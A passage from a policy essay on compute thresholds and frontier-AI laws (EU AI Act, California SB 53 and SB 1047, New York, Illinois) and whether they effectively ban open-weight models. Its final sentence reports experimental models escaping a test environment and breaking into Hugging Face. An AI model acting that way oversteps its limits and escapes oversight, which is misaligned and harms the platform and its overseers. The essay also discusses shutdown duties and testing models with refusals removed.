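Llama 3.1 405B trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, about an eleventh as many. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active for every token, about 7 trillion tokens would reach the threshold. A developer could double the total number of parameters without using more training compute, as long as 95 billion were active for each token. With 95 billion active, the model could train on about 17.5 trillion tokens before reaching the European threshold, slightly more than Llama's total. ChinaTalk argues that counting FLOP therefore makes Chinese models look weaker than they are. China's draft export rules include a separate test of two trillion total parameters.

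Distillation also lowers the count, because under EU rules a developer counts the computation used to generate private training text but not the computation used to train the parent model. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a parent model with 400 billion active parameters would need about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. The developer would add only that amount to its count, less than a tenth of the EU threshold, even if training the parent had taken 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

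Reinforcement learning adds ability after the main training run. The model attempts problems with answers that a computer can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct attempts. DeepSeek made R1 from V3 largely in this way. The EU counts such training towards the compute total, and California's SB 53 also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer still benefits if reinforcement learning improves the model more than the same amount of pre-training compute would have. A commentator quoted in an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons said that many models were probably above the European line, but also that DeepSeek had shown that a company could reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

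Some of a model's ability also comes from the computation it uses to answer a question, which training thresholds don't count. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. If it writes 100,000 tokens where another model writes 1,000, it uses about a hundred times as much computation on the question, often with better results. For this reason, Epoch declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its test scores. Whoever downloads an open-weight model decides how much computation it uses to answer, and the developer cannot limit it.

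Decentralised training spreads a run across computers in many places, connected over the internet. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect coordinated such a run for INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the EU's lower threshold. Spreading out a run does not reduce its total compute, so all the compute in a larger run would still count towards the thresholds. But no single cloud company could confirm the total, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the model. According to Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines usually treat the coordinator of a joint project as the provider, though sometimes it may be the whole group.

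These methods leave developers more room to publish strong models than the critics suggest. They also make thresholds less useful as a safety measure, which is why a very different set of critics objects to thresholds.

### Hooker against Heim and Koessler

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so nobody can predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run. She points out that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a far larger open-weight model from 2023, a year after Falcon's release. Better data, distillation and the techniques developers apply after pre-training all weaken the link between compute and capability.

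She also objects that governments did not justify the numbers they chose. No public model had reached 10^26 when she wrote, so the American threshold was a guess about models that did not exist. If governments use thresholds at all, she thinks they should adjust them over time and combine compute with other measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler accept much of this and want thresholds only as a first filter. They argue that a regulator needs some way to set aside thousands of harmless models before anyone tests them. A threshold can do this if it includes most of the dangerous models and not too many others, even if it doesn't predict how dangerous each one is.

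The counts offer some support to each side. A threshold of 10^26 exempts nearly every model in the world, so it works well for limiting the number of companies with duties, but it also exempts Kimi K3. The European threshold of 10^25 covers Inflection-2, a 2023 model that has long been out of date, while newer models trained with less compute may be stronger. Any fixed threshold will miss some strong models and catch some weak ones, and Hooker is right that better training methods will make both mistakes more common.

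The harm from misclassifying a model depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. If a developer only has to notify a regulator, including a harmless model does little harm, and Heim and Koessler's defence holds. Hooker's objection has more force against the European rule, which presumes that a model above 10^25 poses systemic risk and imposes a full set of duties before anyone has examined it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. This makes the rule safer but gives publishers of open weights less certainty, since staying under 10^25 does not guarantee that they avoid the heavier duties.

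### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Some rules depend on a company's finances as well as its models. California and New York impose the heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. The top tier of the proposed FRONTIER Act would depend on revenue and AI spending alone. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) mentioned developer-focused governance as one possibility, alongside warnings that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining thresholds.

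A company cannot avoid a revenue threshold by redesigning a model, for example by using a mixture-of-experts design or distillation. Regulators can also check accounts more easily than training runs. Rules based on revenue can cover matters that concern a whole company, like the security of its servers or its use of unreleased models. They do not cover universities or people who fine-tune downloaded weights.

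A test based only on revenue would misclassify some developers on Epoch's list. It would treat Aramco, the Saudi oil company, like Google because of its oil sales. Aramco has one model on the list, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Inflection, a startup with two models on the list, would probably have fallen below the revenue threshold, since a young company can spend heavily on training long before it earns much. A test based on AI spending handles both cases better. Combining revenue with a compute threshold, as California does, excludes Aramco but still misses a well-funded startup like Inflection.

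The effect on open-weight models depends on who publishes them. Two of the four in the table come from Meta and Nvidia, whose revenues are far above all of the revenue thresholds, and Meta also spends enough on AI to exceed the proposed spending threshold. The listed models would not bring either company under California's rule, because all of them are below 10^26 operations. Under a rule based on money alone, a company of that size would remain covered even if it published only small models. Under the same rule, a laboratory with little revenue and modest spending could publish a model of any size it could afford to train without entering the top tier.

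## Duties to report and test

Most duties in force above a threshold require a developer to test its model or to inform an authority or the public about it, and publishing the weights does not prevent either. The critics' second premise, that a developer that publishes weights cannot carry out its duties, is therefore wrong about most of them. It may hold for some duties in EU law, where the developer of a systemic-risk model must also reduce the risks it finds and keep doing so after release.

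### Executive Order 14110 and the advice on open weights

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, told the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. The companies had to describe their training plans, list who held the weights and explain how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm, for example by helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

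These provisions did not allow Commerce to stop a release. A company that planned to publish its weights could have reported its plans and test results like any other. Reporting how it protected the weights would have made little sense after publication, but the order required only a description of the company's measures, with no minimum level of security.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final. Grok-3, the earliest model that Epoch estimates was trained with more than 10^26 operations, came out four weeks later. As far as outsiders know, the order never applied to a finished open-weight model.

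The order asked the Commerce Department to study open weights and report on them. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger that publication adds beyond what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to collect evidence on what the models can do, decide in advance which findings would be alarming, and be ready to act on them.

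NTIA's advice fits well with a reporting threshold, since reports on the largest training runs would supply some of the evidence the agency wanted. The order that set the American threshold also led to this advice against restricting open models, which counts against the idea that the threshold was a step towards a ban.

The Trump administration kept the permissive part of NTIA's advice. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to support open-weight models and left the decision to release to the developer. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested some open-weight models, including DeepSeek's in September 2025, which is part of the monitoring NTIA recommended. But without compulsory reports, the government may learn about an open model only when it is released. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)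 mentions a June 2026 executive order that set up a government review of new frontier models, but the review is voluntary.

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

The EU AI Act imposes some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the developer that puts the model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give companies that build on the model the information they need. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

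A developer that publishes weights can meet all of these duties. The documentation covers matters such as the model's architecture, its testing and the energy used to train it, all of which the developer knows however it releases the model.

Article 53 of the Act exempts open-source models from both sets of documentation, and Article 54 exempts their developers from appointing a representative. The European Commission reasons in its guidelines that a developer is already largely transparent if it publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use. It still requires a copyright policy and a training summary because weights reveal little about the training data.

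The exemption also depends on how the developer earns money. A developer loses it by charging for access or by offering the model only on its own website with advertisements. Requiring users' personal data also counts as payment, unless the developer needs the data purely for security. Optional paid support and premium versions are allowed, so a company can give a model away and sell related services.

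A systemic-risk model loses the exemption, whatever its licence. Its developer has to write the two sets of documents and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative. This is extra work, but closed competitors have to do it too, and none of it requires control over the model after release.

### The duties for systemic-risk models

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack. The European Commission expects the work on risks to continue throughout the model's lifecycle, from the start of the large pre-training run and while the model is in use.

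The Act gives little detail on how companies should meet these duties. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it meets its duties, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models.

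The chapter requires a signatory to protect a model's weights from theft only until it publishes or deletes them, so this duty does not rule out open release. The chapter also waives the security commitment for any model less capable than one people can already download. A strong open release therefore relieves developers of weaker closed models of this commitment.

The Code also requires tests that reflect what a realistic attacker could achieve. Safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them, including further training, and the developer must account for how it will release the model. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore assume that some users will remove the model's refusals, and test a version without them.

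OpenAI did something similar before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger one to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. The model still stayed below the level that OpenAI calls "High" capability, and OpenAI released the weights. So a developer can do this kind of test before publication, although OpenAI has far more money and staff than most publishers of open models.

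Signatories normally need independent outside evaluators as well. They don't need them if the new model is no riskier than a suitable reference model that they know well. A developer can get to know a downloadable model well enough by studying it, so existing open models can make compliance easier here too.

The Code calls for developers to monitor a model after release. It suggests measures such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, watching public forums and software repositories, and logging what users ask. A developer can keep logs only for the copies it hosts itself, but one that publishes its weights can still do the rest. Signatories must also give outside researchers free access to the model, and publishing the weights counts as one way to do so.

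The hardest requirement for open models is that signatories may release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Suppose two companies have equally capable models that could help someone build a weapon. One keeps its model closed and blocks dangerous requests, so it may reasonably judge the remaining risk acceptable. The other wants to publish its weights, but it might have to keep them private because anyone could remove the same protections from a published model. The Code lists delaying the publication of weights among its examples of safeguards.

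The EU's rules could amount to a ban on open release for a model that is dangerous without its safeguards. But the ban would follow from the test results, and the compute threshold would determine only which developers had to run the tests. If a model above 10^25 FLOP poses little danger even without its safeguards, its developer can publish it. Critics can reply that the Commission may disagree with the developer's judgement and fine the company, so a cautious developer might withhold weights that were safe to publish.

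### Publishing a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model in Europe

Suppose a company outside the EU plans to train a language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and publish the weights under an open-source licence. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the computation would cost about $21 million.

If a company knows before a training run begins that its total compute will exceed 10^25 floating-point operations, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, giving the total to two significant digits and explaining how it reached that figure.

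With the notification, the company can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and should not count as a systemic-risk model. It has a reasonable case, because Grok 4 used about 17 times as much compute and the Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time. The company has to supply the evidence, such as expected test scores, and cannot rely on planned safeguards, because the Commission regards those as ways to manage a risk that still exists. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model becomes an ordinary general-purpose model and can qualify for the open-source exemption. But the guidelines don't specify how far behind the leading models it has to be, and the heavier duties still apply while the Commission decides.

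If the Commission rejects the argument, the company appoints a representative and prepares the documentation. If it has signed the Code, it also writes a safety framework within four weeks of its notification and at least two weeks before release. It then tests the model with its refusals removed and looks for outside evaluators. There may be few of them, and the Commission has promised to take into account that the field of outside evaluation is still developing.

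By the day the company uploads the weights to a public repository, it should have sent the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It does not need the AI Office's approval or have to wait for a reply.

Afterwards the company watches for signs of misuse and updates its report, normally every six months while the model is among its most capable. It may never learn of some serious incidents involving the model, but when it learns of one, the Code gives it two to 15 days to report it, depending on the harm.

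The company is partly responsible for other people's fine-tuning of its model. Under the one-third rule, someone who modifies the model with more than 10^25 FLOP becomes the provider of the modified version. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how so large a modification will change the risk. This suggests that it does expect developers to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, such as removing a model's refusals, which takes far less than 10^25 FLOP.

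The company can therefore complete every step up to publication. It has difficulty only if someone discovers a serious danger after release and the Commission wants that danger reduced in copies people have already downloaded.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, replaced a bill that the governor had vetoed, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the new bill's approach "very light-touch". According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to others for use, modification or copying. Publishing a model's weights therefore counts as deployment and carries the same duties as launching a chatbot.

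Suppose a startup with less than $500 million in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about $140 million of computation at Heim and Koessler's prices, and publishes its weights. It has to post a page with basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The law accepts a model card, where developers who publish weights usually put this information already.

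The startup must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish employees who raise concerns about it. The civil penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so the startup would not face such a penalty for missing a report.

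If the company's revenue were above $500 million, it would also have to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The company would have to publish summaries of its risk assessments by the time it releases the weights, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. Each violation could cost the company up to $1 million.

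A company publishing weights could meet all of these requirements. The framework has to cover the security of only "unreleased" weights, so that duty ends with publication. The law does not set an acceptable level of risk. The company chooses its own criteria for release and breaks the law if it ignores them. If the company promised in its framework never to publish the weights of a model with certain abilities, the state could enforce that promise.

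California is stricter than NTIA or the EU Code about comparisons with existing models. A company can leave a risk out of its assessment if the information its model gives is also publicly available from "a source other than a foundation model", so it cannot argue that another downloadable model already gives the same help. This rule affects what the company has to assess and disclose, but the company still decides whether to publish the model.

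Developers of open models can easily comply with incident reporting rules, but the rules work less well for these models. The deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and the law doesn't require developers to look for incidents. A company that can't see how people use its weights doesn't break the law if it never learns of an incident. The state will probably hear less about misuse of open models than of closed ones.

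People who fine-tune the startup's model do not inherit the startup's duties, because the law covers developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP.

New York's legislature first took a different approach. In June 2025 it passed a bill that would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For open weights, this could have worked like the EU Code's test of acceptable risk. The bill covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, which she signed in March 2026, removed the prohibition and the cost test and replaced the text with one close to California's. IAPP's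 *The new frontier* calls this change an example of the "Sacramento Effect". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. These requirements resemble a licence because a company may not release a model without meeting them, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the law gives no grounds for rejecting a complete one.

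Only large frontier developers have a duty to file a statement, so a hospital running a downloaded model should be safe from fines for lacking one. Users of open weights might still worry about one badly drafted sentence, which lets the regulator impose a fine of $1,000 a day on "any person" who operates a large frontier model in New York without a current statement. Read alone, that sentence could cover the hospital.

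Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's framework and transparency requirements.

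The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids financial ties between auditor and developer, and forbids the developer from making the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor examines the company's conduct and does not approve individual models, so the company can publish weights before, during or after an audit. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors at first, but this would not by itself delay a release.

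The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. Published weights may stay in circulation indefinitely, so the developer might have to keep the report forever, though this only requires storing a file.

### The duties one by one

| Duty | Where it applies | Can a developer that publishes weights meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Report training plans and test results to the government | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Yes |
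| Report who holds the weights and how they are protected | Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Yes, though the answer means little after publication |
| Document the model for authorities and for companies building on it | EU, Article 53 | Yes; open-source models without systemic risk are exempt |
| Adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content | EU, Article 53 | Yes |
| Notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model | EU, Article 52 | Yes |
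| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | EU, Article 55 | Yes, if it also tests the model without its safeguards |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | EU, Article 55 | Before release, yes, unless the model is too dangerous without safeguards; afterwards, only in part |
| Track and report serious incidents | EU, Article 55 | It can report what it learns, but it cannot see most use |
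| Protect the weights against theft | EU, Article 55 | Yes, until publication, when the Code ends the duty |
| Publish basic facts about the model | California; New York and Illinois from 2027 | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028 | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | California; New York and Illinois from 2027 | Yes, once it discovers them |
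| File a disclosure statement | New York and Illinois from 2027 | Yes |
| Undergo a yearly independent audit | Illinois from 2028 | Yes |

### How developers have responded

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, published in August 2025, contained about two dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of the four developers of open-weight models above 10^25 in the previous section's table, Mistral signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, and Nvidia was not on the list.

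xAI's choice is informative because the safety chapter contains the duties that critics expect to prevent open release. The company objected to the rest of the Code, above all its copyright provisions, and published Grok-2's weights a few weeks later. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. But refusing to sign does not remove the duties in the Act itself.

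Meta's licence terms for Llama 4, published in April 2025, already excluded people who live in the EU and companies based there, although they could use products that others built on the model. The exclusion applies to multimodal models, which process images as well as text, and every Llama 4 model is multimodal.

The compute threshold almost certainly did not cause this. Meta first used the clause in September 2024 for the image models in Llama 3.2, the larger of which had 90 billion parameters. Two months earlier it had licensed Llama 3.1 405B to Europeans, although that model was far above 10^25 FLOP. The Llama 4 models themselves appear to be below the threshold. Meta reported 17 billion active parameters and about 40 trillion training tokens for Llama 4 Scout:

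6 × (17 × 10^9) × (40 × 10^12) ≈ 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 4 Maverick had the same number of active parameters and was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would withhold multimodal models from the EU and blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. The more likely cause is its dispute at the time with European data protection authorities over training on users' posts. The AI Act's ordinary duties may have added to Meta's caution, since they also apply to models of this size.

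EU rules give developers a reason to exclude Europe. According to the European Commission, a developer that clearly rules out any distribution or use of its model in the EU is not the provider there. If another company builds the model into a product for the European market, that company becomes the provider. Meta's clause probably doesn't qualify, because it allows Europeans to use such products. A developer with a stricter clause could shift its duties to smaller European companies, and fewer of them might then use the model.

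Developers have continued to publish weights since the EU duties began in August 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the duties took effect. It reported that the larger model took about 2.1 million H100 hours to train, which is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold at ordinary running speeds. In December 2025 Mistral published Mistral Large 3 under a standard open-source licence. With 41 billion active parameters, that model would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July 2026.

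These releases are weaker evidence than they seem. Grok-2 is clearly above 10^25, but it was already an old model when its weights were released. It is unclear whether some of the others exceed the threshold. Outsiders also cannot count the models that developers kept closed because of the rules. No open-weight model is known to exceed 10^26, so no open release is known to have triggered California's duties.

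The EU rules have had little time to take effect. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also test models itself and ask a provider to recall one. In October it was still reviewing companies' answers to its first questions, according to Arab 48. Models that were on the market before August 2025, including all four open-weight models in the previous section's table, have until August 2027 to comply.

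Early problems with incident reporting have also involved a closed developer. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty over which incidents the law covers may be part of the reason. A publisher of weights would face the same uncertainty with less information about what had happened.

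California's emergency services office must start publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports in January 2027. By the same date, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer, and it must consider the views of the open-source community.

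## Duties to keep control of a model after release

The critics' second premise, that developers cannot carry out their duties after publishing a model's weights, is strongest for duties that assume the developer still controls the model, such as a duty to shut it down. The main example is a California bill, SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

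### What SB 1047 required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and the computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to meet both tests. Epoch's estimate for Grok-3 is more than three times that amount, while Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model on Epoch's list, used about a quarter of that amount. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold by regulation, but not the cost threshold, which would only have been adjusted for inflation.

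Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". A critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a disaster of similar gravity, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

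The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. SB 53, which California passed in 2025 instead, has neither the shutdown requirement nor the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

### Whether shutdown reached downloaded copies

The shutdown requirement alarmed open-source developers more than any other part of the bill. If a developer had to be able to stop every copy of its model, it could never publish the weights. The definition of a full shutdown changed at least twice, and the final version did not include copies outside the developer's control.

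In early June 2024, SB 1047's definition of a shutdown covered copies on computers that the developer or a cloud company held or controlled. It excluded models whose licence the developer had neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately, as is typical of open licences. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exclusion was hard to interpret and did not go far enough. Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed a simpler definition that let developers build the shutdown capability into their hardware instead of the model. The committee told the open-source community that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

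The committee's wording limited the shutdown of derivatives (copies and modified versions) to those the developer controlled, but did not put the same limit on the original model. The final text added that limit.

| Provision | Early June 2024 | Committee version, 18 June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that the developer must be able to shut down | Copies on computers held by the developer or a cloud company, except under standard licences | The covered model, and the derivatives that the developer controls | Only the models and derivatives that the developer controls |
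| Fine-tuning that makes someone else responsible | More than 25% of the original training compute | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP | At least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, costing more than $10 million |
| Standard for preventing harm | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |

Under the final text, a developer could have published its weights and met the shutdown requirement as long as it could still switch off its own copies. It would have needed the same ability during training, when it holds the only copy.

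The bill gave cloud companies a separate shutdown duty, which could have affected some users of downloaded models. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the company had to be able to cut off the machines on which the customer trained or ran its models. The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, which would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days at full speed. A hospital or university running a downloaded model would rarely need a cluster that large.

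### Responsibility for altered copies

The developer's duty to prevent harm was broader than its duty to shut models down. It had to take reasonable care to prevent derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk, and the bill did not limit this duty to derivatives the developer controlled. When testing a model, the developer had to consider how others might modify it, including by removing its safeguards. It could not publish the original model if there was still an unreasonable risk that a modified copy would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

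Someone who used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model, at a cost above $10 million, became a developer with duties of their own. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible. For a model with 405 billion active parameters, 3 × 10^25 FLOP is about 12 trillion tokens of extra training, which is most of the amount used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

The committee itself doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of changes. It noted that GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI says a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. It proposed letting a new state body revise the limit from 2027, as evidence accumulated.

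The August amendments addressed part of this concern by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. A developer had to act as a sensible developer would, rather than give an assurance about every altered copy, and could meet this standard even if a disaster followed. A court could consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol and compare it with those of similar companies.

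The amendments also limited responsibility to harm that the developer's model had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains that a developer would not be responsible if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. But hardly any criminal could build a model that costs more than $100 million to train, so this limit would seldom have protected a developer whose model was dangerous.

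The final text also contained what appears to be a drafting mistake. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that covers only a narrow range, from about 1.4 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Read literally, the definition excluded a copy fine-tuned for $10,000, although cheap alterations are the most common kind. The developer might still have been responsible, because its release of the original could have materially enabled the harm, but a court would have had to decide.

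### What a developer could have owed

California's attorney general could have sought civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $140 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, the maximum penalties would have been $14 million and $42 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, with no such cap.

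The bill would have voided any contract term that waived this liability or shifted it to someone in return for access to the model. Open licences usually disclaim all liability, but that disclaimer would not have protected a developer here.

The developer would also have had to submit a signed statement of compliance every year for as long as the model remained in public use, which could have been indefinitely. If it had published the weights, it might have had to keep assessing the risks of a model it no longer sold.

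*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor et al., 2024) argues that a rule may treat open and closed developers identically and still burden open ones more. One of its main examples is liability for harm that others do with a model. The developer of a published model faces the same liability but has fewer ways to reduce it, since it cannot monitor or withdraw the copies.

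Suppose a model has a 1% chance in each year of use of contributing to a disaster for which its developer must pay $500 million. The expected cost is $5 million a year. A company that retires its closed model after two years has an expected cost of $10 million, and it can lower the annual risk by monitoring users. If people keep using a published model for ten years, its developer has an expected cost of $50 million and may have earned nothing from most of those users.

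In the example the developer always pays, but under SB 1047 it would have paid only if it had broken a duty, for instance by skipping tests or ignoring a bad result. A developer that tested carefully and found no serious danger would have had a good defence. The added burden on open developers would therefore have been small for harmless models and very large for dangerous ones. Ordinary negligence law already imposes some of this liability, although courts have had few chances to apply it to published weights.

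### Li, Ng and the sponsors' replies

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, objected to the bill in *Fortune* in early August 2024. She argued that it would punish developers for other people's misuse, since no developer could predict every use of its model. She also thought a kill switch would discourage programmers from building on open models, because they would fear that someone could shut those models down. She expected universities to suffer most, because they depend on models that large companies publish.

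Li's objection to the kill switch became weaker a few weeks after she made it. The committee's June version had allowed a court to order a developer to delete a model and its weights. The August amendments removed the explicit references to deletion and full shutdown as remedies, and the final definition of full shutdown excluded copies outside the developer's control. Her objection about liability still applied, but only where the developer had failed to take reasonable care.

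Andrew Ng argued that SB 1047 should have regulated uses of AI, not the technology. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If motor makers were liable for every harmful use, he wrote, they would stop making motors or make only very weak ones. The comparison fits a rule that makes developers liable for any harm, but SB 1047 concerned mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, or harm of comparable gravity. Motor makers also have to take reasonable care with their products.

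Wiener replied to the open-source objections while the legislature was still amending the bill. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, he said that the shutdown provision covered only models in the developer's possession, and that a developer would not be liable for a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned. The final text matches what he said about shutdown. His assurance about fine-tuning depends on what counts as "significantly". Someone could spend $9 million altering a model without taking over responsibility for it, and changing how a model behaves costs far less than that.

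Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which Li co-directs, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source communities. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that Meta had warned lawmakers the bill would "jeopardize open-source models".

The two sides were partly discussing different versions of the bill, and partly different models. Wiener was right that the bill left open release possible for a model that tests show to be harmless. But it prohibited publishing a model that could help someone kill thousands of people once its safeguards were gone, and its supporters wanted this. The hard cases are in between, where the tests are inconclusive and a cautious company's lawyers might advise against publishing.

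### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions, regardless of whether anyone used the model for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He did not give open release as a reason for the veto.

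Newsom's first reason for vetoing SB 1047 resembles Hooker's case against compute thresholds, and it would support rules that cover more models, including smaller open ones. His second reason supports Ng's view that the law should look at how people use a model. The veto is therefore poor evidence that the bill would have banned open models, although the bill's critics welcomed it.

Newsom then set up an expert group, led by Li and two others, to recommend safeguards, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The group's report shaped SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. California thus dropped the control duties but kept the duties to publish and report. Because the state never enforced SB 1047, nobody knows how a court would have applied "reasonable care" to a published model.

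### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, revived the idea of a shutdown duty in Congress with a bill that would require companies to be able to stop their systems. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that experimental models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models.

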